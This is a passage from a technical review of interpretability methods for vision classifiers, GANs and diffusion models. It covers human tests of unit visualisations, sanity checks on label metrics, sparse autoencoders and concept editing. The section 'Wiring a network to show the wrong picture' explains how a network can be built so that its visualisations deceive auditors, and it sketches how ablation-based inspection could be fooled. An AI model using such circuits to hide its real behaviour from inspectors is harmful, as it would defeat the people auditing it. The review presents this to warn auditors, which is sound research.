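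Newer synthetic images are somewhat more helpful. In a study of 174 people described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants made better predictions on this task with images from MACO, the method that searches Fourier coefficients, than with older synthetic images. *VITAL* (2025) tries to make synthetic images clearer by matching the distribution of their activations to that of real images. It tested the results on 58 people, but notes that the field still lacks agreed benchmarks.

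### How much of the score is understanding

Participants can also choose correctly between the two photographs without understanding what the unit responds to, by rejecting the one that resembles the unexciting examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the exciting examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

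This changes the comparison between the two networks. An earlier study had scored the ResNet at 83% and the transformer at 80%, which made the ResNet look slightly easier to understand. But relative to each network's own baseline, the ResNet gains 23 points and the transformer about 26. The no-example condition in the study by Borowski and colleagues could not reveal the problem, because it also removed the unexciting examples.

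The earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), compared nine networks using more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for all nine, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. For two networks, the researchers then made the questions harder by drawing the photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range. Even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph excites the unit more than 99% of others do, accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

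People can therefore recognise what activates a unit most and still know little about how it usually behaves. This is probably true of units in generators too. The gap between photographs and synthetic images matters less for generators, because the images that rank highest for a generator's unit are ordinary outputs of that generator.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a measure of image similarity. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's, close to the maximum of 0.82 that random variation in the human scores would allow. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. But their measure also compares each photograph with the unexciting examples, so it may share the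 loophole that Colin and colleagues found.

In a comparable test for generators, a participant would see a unit's top images and then two generated scenes, and predict which scene will change more when the unit is switched off. Running the generator with the unit on and off would give the correct answer. The people who checked dissection's labels had an easier task, since they only judged whether a word fitted regions they could already see.

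### Wiring a network to show the wrong picture

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could deliberately make activation maximisation misleading. They altered Inception V1 so that a unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produced an image of a doughnut for that unit.

The trick relies on a small added classifier, $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by activation maximisation. This is an easy distinction because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. Let $F$ be the activation of the original feather unit and $D$ that of a doughnut unit. With a large constant $k$, the new unit $A$ computes

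$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

Take $k = 100$. For a photograph of feathers with $F = 9$, $D = 1$ and $E = 1$, the formula gives $B = 0$ and $C = 9$, so $A = 9$, as before. During the search, $E = 0$, so $C = 0$ and $A = D$. The gradient then depends only on the doughnut unit, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and could even make the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ occasionally misclassified a photograph as synthetic. They also found a method that needs no such classifier, because synthetic images usually drive units far beyond the activations that photographs produce. They added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero within the normal range and take over above it. All 512 units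 in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

These experiments show that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, so an auditor who receives a network from someone else cannot rely on visualisations alone. They do not show that ordinary training creates similar circuits.

Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered Inception V1 processes photographs of a class and the synthetic image for that class. If the synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do on the way to the last layer. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last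 third.

A faithful synthetic image of a cat might also differ from photographs of cats because it leaves out background such as a sofa or lawn. It should still resemble them more than a photograph of an aeroplane does, but in those layers it was hardly more similar. This is good evidence of a problem in an ordinary network, though the test covered only one visualisation method and the output units of one classifier.

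### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function reaches its highest and lowest values guarantees little about its other values. For example, two functions can both increase throughout from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, with one staying below 0.01 until $x = 0.99$ and the other above 0.99 by $x = 0.01$. Their extremes are identical, yet at $x = 0.5$ one is almost 0 and the other almost 1. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than predict 0.5, which may be wrong by half the range.

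The proof covers neural networks in general, and even convex functions. It concerns guarantees, so it doesn't contradict the finding that synthetic images often help people in practice. The researchers recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining the visualisations with real examples. They add that someone can manipulate the choice of real examples too.

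The point about extremes applies most directly to generators. Setting a unit to zero and then to a high constant also tests only two activation levels, so it doesn't show whether the object grows steadily between them or appears suddenly near the high value.

The fooling circuit applies less directly to GANs. If a researcher ranks images generated from random latent codes, every image is normal output, so a detector has nothing unusual to pick up. Ablation is easier to fool because a block of activations set to exactly zero is very rare in normal use. A malicious designer could add a circuit that detects the zeros and changes the later layers' output. Activations swapped in from another generated image would be harder to detect. Researchers need not suspect an ordinary GAN of containing such a circuit, but the example gives another reason to use replacement values that the later layers normally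 receive.

### Testing the tests for labels

A label's score should favour the right word over words that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that many existing scores depend only on how active the unit is on each input and whether the concept is present there. They compared 18 such scores.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a unit that responds to pets. The unit is active for two photographs of dogs and one of a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The paper defines recall as the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision as the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit.

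| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot tell it from "dog". Only IoU singles out the right label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks, both of which start with the correct concept for a unit. In the first, they delete half of the concept's labels at random, which makes it too narrow. In the second, they add random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both checks. They ran the checks on vision and language models, including units whose function they knew, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The table shows results for real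 units.

| Metric | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
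| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

AUC is the probability that a metric's ranking places a positive example above a negative one. The F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed. Most failures came from rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 10 of 10,000 images, wrongly labelling 10 other images as containing it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%.

IoU is therefore a reasonable choice for dissection, but passing the checks is a minimum requirement. Dissection's 1% rule also makes IoU much less sensitive to labels that are too narrow, although the score still falls when a label is too broad. For example, if the marked region lies entirely inside a class that covers 20% of all pixels, deleting half of the class's labels at random lowers the IoU only from 0.050 to 0.048, whereas doubling them lowers it to 0.025.

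The human evaluation of dissection fares worse under these checks. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking people whether a label fits a unit's most active examples effectively measures recall. Raters who accept "sofa" for the highlighted regions would probably accept "furniture" as well. The 97% approval for the living-room generator's labels is therefore evidence that the labels were not wrong, but only weak evidence that they were specific enough.

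Dissection might work better with plain correlation than with IoU. For units with known concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each metric ranked the right label above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88 and IoU 0.81, perhaps because IoU discards the strength of each activation. In a generator, one could correlate the enlarged feature map directly with the mask, without choosing a threshold.

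None of these metrics can replace an intervention on a generator, because they measure only whether a unit's activity and a concept occur together.

### Three features in two units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts, so a single label describes only part of what it does. Suppose a unit is active on every bed and every window and nowhere else, and that beds and windows cover equal areas. Its IoU with "bed" would be 0.5, well above the 0.34 of the best table unit in the dining-room generator. Dissection would give the unit a high-scoring label that names only one of the two concepts.

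Images made by activation maximisation can have a similar problem. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) made such images for units of several classifiers and found that many other units in the same layer often responded more strongly than the target. Erhan and colleagues had found the opposite in their much smaller networks. Comparing raw values is rough because units can have different activation scales, but an image that excites a unit clearly need not be specific to it.

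A possible reason for polysemantic units is superposition. According to this hypothesis, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains it, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. Imagine two units in a generator that together encode what to draw at one grid position:

| Feature to draw | Unit A | Unit B |
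|---|---|---|
| Window | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Unit A is active for windows and cars, and unit B for trees and cars. The later layers can still distinguish the three features by the combination of the two activations, if only one feature is present at a time. A car gives the pattern (0.8, 0.6), but so does a window at strength 0.8 together with a tree at strength 0.6. The arrangement uses fewer units but causes occasional confusion, which matters little if windows and trees rarely share a position.

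This would complicate ablation. Setting unit A to zero removes the window as intended, but also changes the car's pattern to (0, 0.6), which the later layers would decode as a faint tree. A researcher might conclude that unit A suppresses trees.

The evidence for superposition cited here comes from classifiers and language models. Some units in GAN generators are consistent with it, such as the 311 of 512 living-room units for which people did not agree on a description. But those units might instead control aspects of lighting or layout that people lack a short word for.

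### What a sparse autoencoder changes

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the mixture. Given the activations $h$ at one position, it computes a longer list of features $f$ and reconstructs the activations from them:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f$$

Training adjusts the matrices and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The second term penalises using many features at once. In the example, the columns of $W_d$ could be the directions (1, 0) for window, (0, 1) for tree and (0.8, 0.6) for car, all of length 1. The activations (0.8, 0.6) then have two exact reconstructions. The penalty is $1.4\lambda$ for a window at 0.8 plus a tree at 0.6, but only $\lambda$ for a single car, so training favours the car. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest features. Colin and colleagues, for example, allowed 38 active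 features out of several thousand at each image position.

The autoencoder uses directions instead of single units, and needs neither a list of classes nor labelled images. But the ambiguity remains. If the image really contained a window and a tree, the autoencoder would still detect a car, because the penalty builds in the assumption that few features are active at once. The result also depends on the number of features and the penalty strength the researcher chooses.

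Sparsity doesn't make every feature understandable either. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 people rate sparse features and ordinary neurons, and needed an "uninterpretable" category for features with no recognisable pattern. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking how much of the original activations the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, whether autoencoders trained from different random starts find the same features, and whether a feature is necessary, sufficient and specific for its supposed effect.

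The last group of tests requires interventions. If the images that activate a feature most strongly all show aircraft wings, they suggest a name for the feature, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats sparse features as hypotheses and tests them by changing the features.

### Looking at sparse features

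Researchers can visualise a sparse feature with the same methods they use for a unit, because its activation is also a number computed from the image. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a diffusion model to visualise sparse features from DINOv3. Top images and searches for a maximum therefore have the same weaknesses for sparse features as for units.

Colin and colleagues devised a test without the two-photograph loophole. Participants saw a synthetic image of a sparse feature, nine photographs that excited it and maps of where it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with chance at 50.

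| Vision transformer | Score for locating features | Participants' confidence when describing features, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People could locate features well above chance in all six models. They were most confident about DINOv2, whose features were the hardest to locate, so confidence is a poor substitute for a test. Models whose features were active in compact regions tended to score higher. These results compare models with one another, so they don't measure how much clearer sparse features are than the original units.

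The same test would work for a generator's sparse features if participants clicked where they expected an edit to change the image. This would measure what they understood about each feature's effect as well as its location.

### Editing with them

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, went from visualising sparse features to editing a classifier's weights. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into ten classes. Activation maximisation for one feature gradually produced round objects with the dimples of a golf ball. To weaken a feature, he scaled each weight from that layer to the class scores:

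$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\, 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to activation $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Weakening the main church feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero but barely affected the other classes.

The top images for a "tower" feature included both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening the feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged and slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws. Flovik suggests that the classifier can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass, and that it had learned a spurious negative link between towers and chainsaws.

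The formula itself can also cause side effects, because it weakens every activation the feature uses, including those that other features share. In the two-unit example, weakening "car" with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the weights from unit A by 0.2 and those from unit B by 0.4. The network would then respond to a window at a fifth of its former strength. Flovik found limited side effects with ten classes and somewhat larger ones with a more varied collection of 100 classes.

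He also compared his edit with an adapted version of ROME and with changing the activations directly, and both suppressed a class about as well as his edit did. The successful edit therefore confirms that the church feature affects the classifier's decision, but it does not show that a sparse feature was needed to find or remove that effect.

In a generator, one could subtract a feature's contribution from the activations, $h' = h - f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's column in $W_d$. In the example, this would remove the car completely and leave a window at another position untouched, which ablating unit A could not do. Researchers have begun to make such edits in diffusion models. The edited image shows what changed, but an incorrect decomposition can still mislead. If (0.8, 0.6) actually stood for a window and a tree, subtracting the "car" would erase both.

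## From 2022: intervening on the features of diffusion models

Most of the best text-to-image models are now diffusion models. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) attribute this partly to diffusion training being more stable than GAN training and therefore easier to scale. Researchers have adapted inversion and unit editing to diffusion models. But a diffusion model runs its network many times for each image, so an experimenter has to choose when to intervene as well as where.

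A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a photograph $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$, where $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats two calculations:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon(x_t)$$

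DDIM, the deterministic version of sampling, uses the predicted noise $\epsilon(x_t)$ to estimate the finished image, then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before. With 50 steps, each unit acts 50 times per image, at first on almost pure noise and at the end on an almost finished picture, whereas a GAN's unit acts once. An edit at one step also changes the network's input at the next step, and the network may then strengthen the edit or undo it.

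The network is often a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps to a small bottleneck and enlarges them again. Skip connections carry features directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. In text-to-image models, cross-attention layers add information from the prompt's words to each position in the feature maps.

### Running the sampler backwards

To invert a GAN, researchers search for a latent code. With a diffusion model, they can rearrange the sampler's formula and work from the image back to the noise:

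$$x_t = A_t\, x_{t-1} + B_t\, \epsilon(x_t)$$

The constants $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend only on the noise level at each step, but the right-hand side also includes the network's prediction at $x_t$, the point to be found. The usual method, DDIM inversion, uses the prediction at $x_{t-1}$ instead.

Suppose $x$ is a single number, $A_t = 1$, $B_t = 0.1$ and the network predicts $5x$. If $x_{t-1} = 1$, the correct $x_t$ is 2, because $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$. DDIM inversion computes $1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.5$. Sampling forwards from 1.5 then gives $1.5 - 0.1 \times 7.5 = 0.75$ instead of 1.

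Taking more, smaller steps reduces the error, because the prediction changes less between neighbouring points. For FLUX, a newer model with a related sampler, *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) reports that the LPIPS distance between photograph and reconstruction falls from 0.125 with 8 steps to 0.050 with 16 and 0.020 with 32.

In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) studied where inversion errors appear by generating images from known noise, inverting them and comparing the recovered noise with the original. In the model DeepFloyd IF, the recovered noise had a standard deviation of 0.46 in smooth areas such as sky and 0.72 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise. Most of the error in smooth areas arose in the first tenth of the inversion steps. The outlines of objects remained visible in the recovered noise, and new prompts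 changed the image less when generation started from this noise.

They corrected much of this by replacing the first 4% of inversion steps with random noise. In DeepFloyd IF, the strongest correlations between nearby pixels fell from 0.64 to 0.05, the same as in true noise, and the reconstruction error stayed at 0.07. In another model, DiT, the error rose from 0.05 to 0.07.

Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SSI-DM*, give a mathematical reason for the trouble near the clean image. The quantity the model has to estimate grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as the noise level $\sigma$ approaches zero, which magnifies the network's errors. Their method also adds a little noise before inverting. By adding different noise each time, they recovered starting points that were almost at right angles to one another yet produced nearly the same image, so a photograph has no single starting noise.

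Inversion is also less useful for diagnosis than it was with GANs. A progressive GAN represents a photograph with only 512 numbers, so a tourist missing from the reconstruction suggests that the GAN may be unable to generate one. The starting noise of a diffusion model has as many numbers as the image, or as the compressed version of the image that many models work on. The tourist may therefore reappear in the reconstruction only because the noise preserved the outline.

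### Directions in the bottleneck

The nearest counterpart to StyleGAN's W space is h-space, which *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) defines as the activations after the deepest layer of the U-Net's bottleneck. In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh introduced a way to edit it called Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process). *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that Asyrp first inverts a photograph to noise, then regenerates the image while adding an offset to the bottleneck activations. It uses the altered prediction only to compute $\hat x_0$ and keeps the original prediction for the other term in the sampler's formula.

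The predicted noise enters the formula twice with opposite signs, so most of a change to it cancels out. With $a_t = 0.50$ and $a_{t-1} = 0.52$, changing the prediction by $\Delta$ shifts the first term by $-0.72\Delta$ and the second by $+0.69\Delta$, which moves $x_{t-1}$ by only $-0.03\Delta$. Changing only the first term moves it by the full $-0.72\Delta$, about 25 times as much. Asyrp may therefore do little more than amplify the edit. The paper that defines h-space found that adding a larger offset in the ordinary way gave very similar images, without the second pass through the U-Net that Asyrp requires at every step.

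According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), Asyrp edits only the steps up to a cutoff. Its directions, like those in GANs, can also change attributes other than the intended one. When He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, increased the strength of a "smile" direction, the person's identity, hairstyle and gender changed too. They trained a sparse autoencoder on h-space and used 1,000 photographs per attribute to learn which of its features to edit. They scored the edits by dividing the average change in the chosen attribute by the average change in the others, using classifiers to measure both.

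| Edit | Asyrp | CASL |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 | 4.47 |
| Beard | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 1.06 |

CASL did better on all four, but its results varied widely between images (±2.3 around the average for smiling). A ratio near 1 means enlarging the nose changed a typical unrelated attribute about as much as it changed the nose.

### Painting with sparse features

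Surkov and colleagues edited sparse features in SDXL Turbo, a version of the model SDXL that needs only one to four steps. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four blocks containing cross-attention. Each autoencoder learned 5,120 features from the block's update $\Delta$, which is what the block adds to its input. To switch on a feature with direction $f$, they changed the update at grid position $(i,j)$ to

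$$\Delta'_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f$$

where $A_{ij}$ sets the strength, and a negative value switches the feature off. Users of their program SAEPaint draw $A$ with a brush, much as users of GAN Paint switched units on and off.

To measure the effects, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and from prompts that differed in one respect, such as naming a pig instead of a bunny. They located the animals with a segmentation network, then subtracted the most distinctive features of one animal while generating its image and added those of the other. They did the same with individual neurons and with whole activation vectors. For a given amount of change to the image, the sparse features came closest to the requested edit in eight of nine categories. Copying whole activations was also highly effective, so the main advantage of sparse features may be finer control.

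Deleting objects was the exception. In one common failure, the object moved to another part of the picture. The prompt still named the object, so cross-attention could probably add it again at positions the researchers had not edited. An unconditional GAN has no prompt, and objects that ablation failed to remove there mostly shrank or changed in place.

Features for adding or changing objects came mostly from the first block after the bottleneck, and those for colour, material, background and style from the next one. A block just before the bottleneck strongly affected the composition when the researchers painted with its features by hand, although the automatic method rarely chose them. *TIDE* (2025) also cites evidence that objects and style depend on different cross-attention blocks.

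### Layout first, style later

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi studied the effect of timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4, run for 50 steps (*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, 2025). They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the first, middle and final steps. They labelled a feature with an object only if the feature's region and the object's region had an IoU above 0.5, whereas GAN dissection had accepted an IoU of about 0.05.

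They used the active features to predict where the objects in a prompt would appear. At the first step, bottleneck features predicted the final masks with an IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable.

To test whether the features controlled the layout, they boosted an object's features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. They repeated this for ten objects and all four quarters. To test style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, across the whole image and checked whether CLIP rated the image as closer to that style.

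| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter | Image closer to the chosen style | LPIPS change from the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of denoising | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

The chance rate for the quarters is 25%. The style test is easier to pass than it seems, because it counts any increase in the CLIP score as a success, so a random change would pass about half the time. But the average increase was also about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two.

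Tinaz and colleagues set the strength of the layout edits to 4,000 in the first stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so some of the gap between 80% and 35% could come from these settings. The weaker middle-stage edits still had visible effects. When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a tea cup in the top left turned into another book. This fits their conclusion that the layout is fixed by the middle stage.

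Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early edits needed so much strength because skip connections, which a progressive GAN lacks, carry information around the bottleneck. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) tested these connections in Stable Diffusion by swapping their contents between images. One pair determined the spatial structure of the resulting image, while those closest to h-space had little effect.

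The simplest relative of activation maximisation is to show the images that activate a feature most, and this also has to take timing into account. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts features by when they act. The top images for one early feature all had a woman as the main subject, those for a middle feature showed house fronts, and those for a late feature showed necklaces. Of the eight late features considered, only the necklace feature had top images that shared an object, so the apparent progression from subject to detail may not hold generally.

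### One dictionary for all steps

Separate autoencoders make it hard to follow a concept from step to step, because feature 100 at one step may not correspond to feature 100 at another. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single autoencoder for four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps, with small adjustments for each block and step to account for differences in their activations. The shared autoencoder left 40% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 49% for the separate autoencoders from SDXL Turbo.

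They found that concepts moved through the network during generation. For most concepts, the block before the bottleneck contributed most at first, but its share then fell while those of the bottleneck and a later block rose. For trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, a feature in the earlier block likewise faded as another grew in the later one. Switching off a feature in one block at one step therefore tests only part of how the model draws a horse.

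To erase a concept, Lei and Yao compared prompts with and without it, chose ten features per block and subtracted them throughout generation. A nudity detector flagged 59 of 142 images from the unmodified SDXL. After the edit, it flagged only one, because of a bare foot. UCE, an earlier method, changes the cross-attention weights with a direct formula, much like rewriting a layer in a GAN. The detector flagged 37 images after that edit. These counts do not measure how much the edits changed the rest of each picture.

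Some erasures had side effects that resemble the problems with GAN units. Feature 6223 was active on the bodies of horses, cats and dogs, so suppressing it to remove one animal can affect the others. Erasing a horse sometimes produced a person with a similar outline. When Lei and Yao erased a green truck, the green spread into the background. Styles such as cyberpunk were harder to remove than objects, and suppressing even 50 features per block usually only weakened them.

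### How the results compare with GANs

In both GANs and diffusion models, researchers can add a feature at a chosen position and see a local change. In a progressive GAN, the architecture limits how far the change can spread. The diffusion model blocks that Surkov and colleagues edited also contain self-attention, which connects every position to every other, and later denoising steps can spread the change further. When the effect stays local in these blocks, it is because of what the model learned in training.

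Context also matters in GANs and diffusion models. GAN door units produced doors on buildings but almost never in the sky. Surkov and colleagues found that features from the first block after the bottleneck could change local details if the surroundings were suitable. They judged this by eye, whereas Bau and colleagues had measured the effect of context in GANs.

These diffusion models also resemble StyleGAN in setting layout before style. StyleGAN's early layers mainly set the layout and its later ones the colours. Surkov and colleagues found a comparable progression across the blocks of SDXL Turbo within a single pass, while in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the progression runs across steps. The number of passes may therefore determine whether a model separates layout from style across blocks or across steps. The bottleneck's role is less consistent. Its features contributed little to the edits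 in SDXL Turbo, but Tinaz and colleagues could use it to move objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two studies used different models, tasks and edit strengths, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

### Variational autoencoders for images and tables

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings about image generators apply to other data. They trained 75 VAEs of five designs on four tables of data, including census records and wine measurements, and on dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes. They measured each latent number's causal effect by varying the number across its usual range and averaging the change in the output. They also measured modularity, the extent to which different groups of inputs affect separate latent numbers.

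The average causal effect was 0.113 for tables and 0.150 for images, and modularity was 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images. Modularity was therefore about a quarter lower for tables, not half as given in the paper's abstract. The β-VAE, which compresses its latent code more strongly than a standard VAE, had an average effect of only 0.0003 on the census data, compared with 0.078 for the standard VAE, whereas on dSprites the two scored 0.133 and 0.168.

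According to the paper's subtitle, image-domain interpretability "fails" on tabular data, but the paper concludes only that some patterns transfer and others do not. The census β-VAE reconstructed its data about half as well as the standard VAE, so its near-zero score is a correct measurement of a latent code that does very little. Another test failed on both images and tables. It froze one encoder layer at a time to measure how much of an effect passed through that layer, and the result was nearly always 100% because these encoders have only one path. dSprites is much simpler than photographs, and its shapes and positions vary independently, which makes modular codes easier to learn.

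### Generators built to be interpretable

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that post-hoc tools can explain language models but cannot change their behaviour systematically and at scale. Sparse autoencoders need so many features that running them inside a deployed model is inefficient. Lighter tools, such as model editing, change one kind of behaviour at a time and need labelled data for each. Yang also cites a study in which steering could not reliably correct a model's outputs even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

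The alternative is a model that computes its output through several human-readable checkpoints, with everything after each checkpoint depending on its value. Changing a checkpoint would then be certain to affect the result. Surkov and colleagues describe one step in this direction by Ismail and colleagues, who build a layer of named concepts into image generators, including diffusion models, but need training data labelled with those concepts.

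Yang concedes that such models have drawbacks. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but only $d$ exactly perpendicular ones. Giving every direction a separate meaning would sharply reduce the number of concepts a model could represent, so Yang asks for only a few readable checkpoints. Nobody has yet built a vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose model, and most existing systems of this kind work only in narrow domains.

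The experiments on diffusion models partly answer Yang's criticism. Lei and Yao used one autoencoder of 28.1 million parameters to suppress most of the 16 concepts they tried. But they had to select features for each concept separately, and much of the variance remained unexplained, so Yang's concern about the tools' own errors still applies.

Readable checkpoints can also leave out important information. At every step, a diffusion model produces an estimate of the finished image, which serves as a checkpoint because altering it changes the later steps. Tinaz and colleagues could not recognise anything in the estimate at the first step, although the hidden features already predicted the image's rough layout. Even a generator with checkpoints might therefore need post-hoc tools to explain the computation between them.

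### GANs in 2026

GANs remain useful where speed or a compact latent code matters. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that diffusion models lack such a code. Recent uses of GANs described earlier include real-time face stylisation with StyleGAN, Wang and Ponce's experiments on living neurons with BigGAN, and Lu and colleagues' comparisons of StyleGAN models with diffusion models.

Some diffusion models still use adversarial training. SDXL Turbo's developers trained it partly with a discriminator so that it could produce good images in only a few steps.
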